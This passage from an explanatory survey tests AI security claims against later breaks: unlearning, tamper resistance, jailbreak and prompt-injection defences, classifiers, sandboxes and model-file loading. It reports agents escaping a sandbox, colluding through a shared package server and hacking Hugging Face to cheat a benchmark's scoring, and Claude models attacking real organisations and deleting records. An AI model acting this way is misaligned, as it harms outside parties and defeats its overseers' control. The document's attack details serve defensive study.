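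Two of the three methods did better, with recovery rates below 35%, when Deeb and Roger first taught the model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them. Many researchers test unlearning on invented facts of this kind, which may make a method look better than it is.

These attacks need access to the weights, so under the coding rule they are out-of-scope breaks of RMU as a protection for closed models. But they do refute Li and colleagues' explanation that RMU succeeded because it does more than hide the information.

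Unlearning can also be reversed by accident. Companies often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called *quantisation*. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, rounding to the nearest tenth erases the change, because both values round to 0.5. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) therefore tests unlearned models after quantisation as well as after fine-tuning and jailbreaks. It finds that the methods that resist relearning from closely related text tend not to be the best at resisting fine-tuning on other subjects. In May 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* still described current methods as easy to reverse, sometimes by a customer who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose.

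### Weights that resist tampering

Excluding fine-tuning makes sense for a company that keeps its weights private. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them can train them further, so a protection for these models has to survive fine-tuning.

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy still does badly on hazardous questions. This is adversarial training with fine-tuning attacks instead of altered pixels, and like the image version, it protects mainly against attacks similar to the simulated ones. According to Deeb and Roger, the TAR paper showed that the method fails against fine-tuning that changes only a small number of parameters. Łucki and colleagues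 also say that TAR stops some fine-tuning attacks and has no effect on others.

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an earlier method called RepNoise, and found that changing the attacker's training settings could defeat both, though the break of TAR, four months after its publication, was only partial. Deeb and Roger had already found that, after trying enough settings, they could get as much out of a model protected by RepNoise as out of an unprotected one. An attacker with a copy of the weights can try as many settings as the budget allows.

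Later work, including *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), has reached largely similar conclusions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the latest International AI Safety Report, which describes tamper resistance as promising but so far hard to achieve robustly.

The methods are hard to compare because their inventors use different attacks and different measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models to make comparison easier. Few developers publish such tests for their own models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model whose developer reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

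### Leaving the knowledge out

SISA works because the final models were never trained on the deleted record. Developers can apply the same idea to dangerous knowledge by filtering it out of the text before *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a vast collection of documents. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Deeb and Roger had dismissed such filtering as impractical a year earlier because the collections are so large. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about these threats, whereas ten examples had undone RMU.

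*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering of pretraining data the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, taking orders of magnitude more computation to undo than changes made after training. It also applies filtering to models trained on protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

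In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to predict such text badly. To bring the one-billion-weight model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, and the model was small by current standards, but the gain in resistance improved relative to the side effects as the models got larger.

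Filtering training data makes knowledge harder to restore, but someone with enough text and computing power can still teach a filtered model what it missed. Filtering also doesn't change models that are already public, and it can remove useful knowledge, because the biology that helps an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that such dual-use knowledge is hard to filter well but still considers filtering safer than the safeguards developers now add after training. It suggests that companies could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users an unfiltered one.

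O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had fetched it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that unlearning has the same weakness, because models that learn well from their prompts can regain information that developers have removed. As models get better at finding and using documents, what their weights contain will probably matter less.

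## Filters and other defences around language models

Developers can also leave dangerous or private material in a model and try to control its inputs and outputs. The simplest method is a filter that compares the output with text the model must not repeat.

### A filter against exact copies

Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it word for word, which may expose private data or infringe copyright. GitHub therefore gave users of Copilot, its programming assistant, an option to "block suggestions matching public code". In 2022 the filter blocked suggestions that overlapped a training example by about 150 characters.

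In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found that near-copies still got through, even when nobody was trying to obtain them. Some differed from the original only in capital letters, spacing or small errors. Copilot also wrote out a famous function from the video game Quake with its variables renamed, which a programmer would recognise but which no longer matched the original exactly. GitHub's documentation said the filter ignored spacing, so the copies that differed only in spacing are a partial break of that claim. The renamed code is not a break, because GitHub had promised to block only code that matched.

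GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one and tested it on models whose training text is public. Before the model writes a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens found at least ten times in the training text. If so, the model must choose a different token. This stops exact copying of those runs, but a model can satisfy the filter with few changes. Changing every tenth token in a 50-token passage breaks every run of ten but keeps 45 of the original tokens.

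The filter made the model's continuations less similar to the originals. They still scored about 0.6 on average for overlapping word sequences, where 1 means identical, and some remained close copies. The filter blocked only what met its definition of copying, but people care about a broader kind that is hard to define. Dangerous answers are even harder to define, because the same chemistry can appear in a textbook and in a plan for an attack.

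### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and four kinds of defence

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user. In a prompt injection it is an outsider, whose planted instructions might make an assistant leak the user's private files. Developers use four main kinds of defence against these attacks:

- *Added instructions* in the prompt tell the model which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted material.
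- *Extra training* on examples of attacks teaches the model to resist them.
- *Classifiers* are separate models that read the input, the output or both, and block whatever they judge harmful.
- *Hidden checks* give the model a small test that the attacker doesn't know about. If the model fails the test, the developer assumes that something in the input has taken control.

### Twelve published defences

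Nasr and colleagues retested 12 recent, well-known defences of all four kinds in October 2025. They chose them to cover a wide range of techniques and used no sampling rule, so the results do not give a failure rate for published defences in general. They tested each defence separately, mostly on the tasks its inventors had used, with whichever attack they expected to work best. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic graders make mistakes.

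The table gives the highest success rate they reported for an automated attack on each defence.

| Defence | Kind | Aimed at | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (2024) | Added instructions | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (2024) | Added instructions | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO (2024) | Added instructions | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (2024) | Extra training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
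| StruQ (2024) | Extra training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign (2025) | Extra training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI (2024) | Classifier | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard (2025) | Classifier | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| Model Armor (2025) | Classifier | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard (2025) | Classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel (2025) | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every test |
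| MELON (2025) | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 95% |

Earlier tests had found much lower attack success rates. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a rate of 2% in July 2025, three months before the retest, and Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. A standard set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

Under the coding rule, PIGuard counts as partially broken and the other 11 defences as fully broken. The result for Model Armor, a proprietary Google product, is the most open to dispute, because the attackers could see each detector's confidence score and an outsider might not be able to see Model Armor's.

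MELON relies on keeping the wording of its hidden check secret, but this secrecy added little protection. An attack designed without any knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and full knowledge raised that to 95%.

Many of the successful prompt injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless ones. Designs that restrict what an agent can do with untrusted text do not need to recognise the attack.

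In the competition with more than 500 people, participants made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. They also got 123 injections past the detectors at their strictest setting. In a selected set of scenarios, participants succeeded in all of them, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none. This comparison favours people, because only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed for a scenario to count.

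Nasr and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They left open how much an attack would cost, which matters to a company deciding whether a filter is worth running.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented attempt to make jailbreaks harder is a series of classifiers from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution. They used a language model to generate thousands of harmless and harmful examples from the list, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

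The classifiers are meant to prevent *universal jailbreaks*, which are single methods for getting detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. Sharma and colleagues argued that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need reliable help with many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong. They concluded that defending against universal jailbreaks "while maintaining practical deployment viability is tractable".

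Their main evidence came from *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system to test it. The researchers invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 took part, for a combined total of an estimated 4,700 hours. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to show a success, but an engineering error had let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm.

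That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the improved version from 3 to 10 February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's account of the challenge, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 conversations and about 3,700 hours of effort. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

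This was a partial break about a week after the claim. The classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attack, and Anthropic had warned that they might not stop every universal jailbreak. The contest was also easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have repaired them.

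Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, objected to requiring a jailbreak to work on every question, because he thought one that worked on only some would still reveal a worrying gap. His objection is strongest for attackers with some expertise, who may need help with only one or two steps. In the first test, people extracted some harmful information, though under the strictest scoring nobody got more than six of the ten answers.

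### Cheaper classifiers and a stronger attack

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses in the 2025 design and describes three successors. In the old design, one classifier judged the answer without seeing the question. The first successor, an *exchange classifier*, reads both. The second sends everything through a small classifier and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger one.

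The third replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the activations that the guarded model has already computed. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. For one publicly available model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes on about 5.5% of conversations, and the final score is a weighted average:

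final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Red-teamers attacked all four systems. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
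| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell by a large amount, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the tests found so few serious flaws. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different guarded models, and some used different questions and rewards.

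In 1,736 hours of work on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. But experts working outside the reward programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

On 17 February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Anthropic's deployed classifiers. On 25 harmful biology questions, the attack got past the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time across the three Claude models they protect. One strong attack was enough to count as a full break for image classifiers, and by that standard Anthropic's classifiers were fully broken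 about a year after the first claim. They still stopped most of the other 27 jailbreaks in the study nearly every time.

Jailbreaking can make a model's answers worse, as defenders had hoped, but newer models lose much less performance. Under two earlier attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Averaged over the 28 jailbreaks, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%, and just 2% under the strongest attack. Zhu, Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe to release.

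Google has also adopted cheap monitoring, deploying probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as accurately as a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

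### The cost of a jailbreak

There is good evidence that jailbreaking the best-protected models has become harder. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart, and experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Protection was often much weaker outside biology, and more capable models were not noticeably more robust.

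Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, compared companies' protections in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from papers, code collections and online forums. In July 2026 they tested each of four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 chosen by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas.

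| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical minimum, because the researchers had no successes from which to calculate an average. Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-chosen combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

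Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust themselves to a model's replies. This makes the comparison between companies fair and easy to repeat, but it also makes the test largely static. The zeros for Claude and GPT are therefore weak evidence of resistance to the kind of attack that had defeated Anthropic's deployed classifiers five months earlier.

Adaptive tests of similar models found more weaknesses. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Fixed disguises worked in 0.04% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, while the best adaptive search worked on 5.0% of the requests. Franco also covered subjects such as misinformation and fraud, and counted individual harmful answers. A model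 can therefore have no known universal jailbreak and still give hundreds of harmful answers.

Newer models did not always resist attacks better. The two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full on all three models had a combined success rate of 5.8% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the rise.

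### Theoretical limits on filtering

Some researchers doubt that any filter could catch everything harmful. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that read prompts before they reach an untrusted model, run significantly faster than the model and cannot see its internal workings. They prove that for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there are a model and a set of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

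The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are quick to set but take a long series of steps to solve. One such puzzle asks for the remainder when x^(2^t) is divided by N, where N is the product of two secret prime numbers. The solver starts with x and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N each time. The setter can use the primes to take a shortcut.

With the toy values N = 77, x = 3 and t = 1,000, the solver needs 1,000 squarings. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so the remainders repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. Since 2^1000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60, the setter can compute 3^16 instead and get the answer, 25, in a few steps. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody is expected to find them from N. A model with enough time to solve such a puzzle can read something a faster filter cannot.

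Ball and colleagues also show that giving the filter more time does not always help. If standard encryption methods are secure and the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no filter that runs in a realistic time can detect the harmful prompts. They also prove that for any model, there are a second model and a standard of harm for which an output filter cannot distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

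These theorems show that some models cannot be filtered, but they do not show this for Claude or Gemini. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real thefts. The results are most relevant to a model that might cooperate with an attacker. They apply less directly to probes, which read the model's internal activations.

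An incomplete filter can also be useful. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, still call detectors "useful" for blocking unsophisticated attacks. UK AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models delays the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. That benefit depends on the least protected of the comparable models, because someone who can't afford to spend $14,000 searching for a jailbreak in one model may be able to spend $58 searching for one in another.

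## Sandboxes for AI agents and safe loading of model files

A *sandbox* limits what a program can reach, whatever the program's purpose, so unlike a filter, it does not have to recognise harmful text. AI companies use sandboxes to test *agents*, which are language models that run commands and operate other software.

A sandbox usually gives a program a private set of files, blocks some or all network connections, and withholds *credentials*, the passwords and access keys that would let the program act elsewhere in someone else's name. A *container* does this while sharing the core of the host computer's operating system. A *virtual machine* simulates a whole computer with its own operating system, so a flaw in that system does not directly expose the host.

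The makers of sandbox software promise that code inside can leave only through openings the operator allows. A programming error can break that promise, even in systems with formal proofs. But the promise doesn't cover which openings the operator allows or where they lead. For example, a company might cut an agent off from the internet but let it download software from an internal server. If that server fetches any web page on request, the agent can reach the whole internet even though the sandbox software works as promised.

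An attack that defeats a barrier is evidence against the software, while one that goes through a gap the operator left is evidence against how the software was set up. The two problems need different repairs, though the difference may not matter to the victim.

### Why opening a model file can run code

A model's weights are only numbers, but PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saves them by default with *pickle*, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include function calls. Opening the file carries out these instructions, including any harmful ones an attacker has added.

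*Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, that tried to connect the user's machine to a remote computer and give that computer control of it. Security researchers may have made that model. PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns that models "are programs" and recommends running untrusted ones in a sandbox.

PyTorch 1.13, released in October 2022, added a restricted way of loading files, an option called `weights_only`. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the note that introduced it, said it "addresses the security issue" of files running arbitrary code. With the option on, the loader accepts only a short list of harmless types, such as numbers, text, lists and *tensors*, the grids of numbers that hold a model's weights. PyTorch's security policy later called this "secure to our knowledge" and said never to load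 an untrusted file without it.

On 18 April 2025, OSV (2025), a public database of software flaws, published CVE-2025-32434, a flaw discovered by Ji'an Zhou that let a malicious file run an attacker's commands even with the option on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. This was a full break because the option was meant to stop files from running code. It came about two and a half years after the claim, and it also exposed people who had followed PyTorch's advice.

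Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made restricted loading the default. The accompanying policy still included the phrase "secure to our knowledge", but in October 2025 the developers added a list of limits to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the guide to saving and loading. According to PyTorch, restricted loading "narrows the surface" for attacks but does not stop a file from crashing or hanging a program, and may still let it corrupt the computer's memory.

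A flaw of that kind became public three months later. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) reports that a malicious file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. This partly broke the claim made with version 2.6.0 a year earlier, although the October wording had allowed for such a flaw. Version 2.10.0 fixed it, but only for people who install that version. Debian, which makes a version of Linux, lists two of its older PyTorch packages as vulnerable on its page *CVE-2026-24747*.

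Some users instead scan pickle files for suspicious code before opening them. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported three critical flaws in Picklescan, one such scanner, that let malicious models go undetected.

### Safetensors

The *safetensors* format avoids the problem by storing no code for the loader to run. A file begins with a header that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. For a grid of two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers, the header specifies a span of 24 bytes, four for each number.

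Three organisations that wanted to adopt the safetensors format commissioned an audit from the security company Trail of Bits. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings from two person-weeks of work, with none rated high severity and three rated medium.

The most notable flaw was that the loader did not check whether the data ended at the point given in the header. An attacker could append data to create a file that was also valid in another format, so two programs would load different models from it. According to the library's documentation on docs.rs, the header must now account for every byte, which rules out such files.

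Only one finding involved running code, and it concerned a separate tool that converts old PyTorch files and must load them first. HiddenLayer, a security startup, also showed how to compromise safetensors, starting with a malicious PyTorch model. Moving to a safer format therefore carries some risk while people still have old files to convert.

Two person-weeks is a short review, but safetensors should still do better than restricted loading because its files contain no instructions, whereas PyTorch's restricted loader has to separate acceptable instructions from dangerous ones. According to PyTorch's policy, safetensors is the safest choice but the most restricted in what it can store. It also protects only loading, so a safetensors file can still contain a model trained to give harmful answers.

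EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that the three organisations would move towards using safetensors for all their saved models. The format joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. One supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* called it a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models.

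### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox during a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses on its public models, to measure the agents' full ability.

Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet access. It could install software through Artifactory, a package server shared by all the agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but both kinds of isolation failed, in different ways.

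Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used Artifactory as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, so it never isolated the agents from each other, and they needed only the permissions for installing packages to communicate through it.

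OpenAI's technical report says that on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. Network controls stopped one of them from reaching the internet, so it got around them by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory. An earlier statement from OpenAI (2026) said that the flaw had been unknown until then. This was a full break, because the controls were meant to prevent unauthorised connections. This report gives no time to break, because the sandbox was an internal arrangement and not a dated public claim.

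Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym scored their answers so that they could cheat. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

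OpenAI had several warnings. Agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. After Artifactory failed on 4 July, engineers rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, but Greenblatt (2026) notes that they were not asked to assess how well the safeguards worked. The account of how the barriers failed therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

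Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need access to this kind of server. OpenAI reported that some research work required software packages. The company has since removed Artifactory from this environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk agents and puts two independent layers of network control around them, so that one unknown flaw should no longer be enough to get past both. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

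### Four incidents without a barrier

Anthropic's Claude models also attacked real organisations during tests, but nothing blocked their access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents, all from exercises in which the model had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment, as Anthropic said when it disclosed the first three incidents in July.

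| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Tested whether the internet was real, first decided it was a replica, and stopped when it concluded otherwise |
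| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

The isolation was never in place in these incidents, and a sentence in a prompt does not block a connection, so they are not breaks of a sandbox. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

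An operator can find an open connection before a test by trying to reach an outside address, but this check would not have revealed the unknown flaws in Artifactory. Even so, nobody found the open connection in time. The earliest incident dates from January 2026 and was discovered only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

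Without a barrier, safety depended entirely on the model's behavior. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would also have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

In a separate test by UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so the case is not evidence of whether network isolation works.

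### How often models step outside

In its September assessment, Anthropic also tested how models behave when they can complete a task only by exceeding the task's limits. Some tasks required probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Another simulated the Mythos 5 incident, using an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. In the simulated incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

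This is a large improvement in the models' behaviour, but it is not evidence that sandboxes have become stronger. The testers deliberately misconfigured the exercise, so the figures don't show how often the models could escape a correctly configured sandbox. A newer model may be less likely to try to leave a sandbox but better at finding flaws in one.

Anthropic says uncertainty about the test setup makes it hard to know how concerning the 30% rate is. It is also cautious about applying the results to the real world, because the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

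Even a much lower rate would matter for a company that runs many agents at once. Suppose, for example, that each agent had a 1% chance of reaching outside its sandbox. In 100 independent runs, the chance that at least one agent would do so is 63%. Among 1,200 agents, the number on OpenAI's message board, an average of 12 would do so. The agents in that incident also shared what they found.

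## Guarantees with proofs: differential privacy and certified robustness

Some protections come with mathematical proofs. Differential privacy limits how much a published result, such as a statistic or a trained model, can reveal about any one person in the data. Certified robustness guarantees that small enough changes to a picture won't alter a classifier's answer. Researchers have broken systems that came with such proofs, usually because the system did not do what the proof described.

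### The definition of differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It applies to procedures that involve chance. Let M be the procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. In the version used by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every such pair, and every set S of possible results, satisfies

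Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that M behaves almost the same with or without any one record. The δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails, preferably less than one divided by the number of records.

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. One patient can change the true count by at most 1, which is the count's *sensitivity*. The hospital adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, the usual choice, with a typical size of the sensitivity divided by ε, so with ε = 0.5 the noise is typically about 2. If the true count is 100 with Ana's record and 99 without it, a published count of 103 is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely with her record as without it. No published count is more than 1.65 times as likely in one case as in the other.

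The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and further analysis of the published number can't weaken it. But privacy losses add up, so if the hospital publishes two such counts, each with ε = 0.5, the total ε is 1.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Abadi and colleagues trained neural networks this way with a method called DP-SGD. Each training step has four parts:

1. The computer picks a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each one.
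2. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, which is known as clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the weights.

Clipping with C = 1 shrinks a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). If σ = 4, the noise in each coordinate is typically about 4, enough to hide one example's contribution. A pattern shared by a whole batch of 600 examples is still detectable, because contributions of 0.6 from each example add up to 360.

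The proof must account for the privacy lost over thousands of training steps. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and batches of 1% of the data, the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34, but Abadi and colleagues proved that the same training satisfies ε = 1.26. A published ε is therefore an upper limit, and the actual privacy loss may be smaller.

Differential privacy assumes an unusually strong attacker, who may know the whole training procedure, have the finished weights and even control every other record in the data. Unlike secure aggregation, it also limits what a total reveals about one contributor. However, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the added noise often makes models significantly less accurate and that the method can amplify existing biases.

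### What a given ε rules out

An attacker might test whether someone's record was in a model's training data. The test's true positive rate (TPR) is how often it flags models that did use the record, and its false positive rate (FPR) is how often it flags models that did not. The definition of differential privacy implies that

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

*Ask the Experts* (2026) traces the interpretation of differential privacy as a limit on an attacker's true positive rate to Wasserman and Zhou in 2010. With a false positive rate of 1% and δ near zero, ε = 1 limits the true positive rate to 2.7%. With ε = 8, the same formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit at all because a rate cannot exceed 100%, and a companion bound lowers the limit only to 99.97%. A large ε can still restrict an attacker who needs to be nearly certain, since at a false positive rate of 0.01% the limit for ε = 8 is 30%.

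The same mathematics limits how much an attacker's beliefs can change. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, says that values of ε above 5 "don't look great" by this measure. With ε = 7, an attacker who starts out 1% sure that a person is in the data could end up 92% sure. That is the worst case the proof allows, and known attacks may not come close to it.

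The meaning of ε also depends on whether the guarantee covers a single record or everything one person contributed. Someone with ten records, each protected at ε = 1, has a combined ε of 10.

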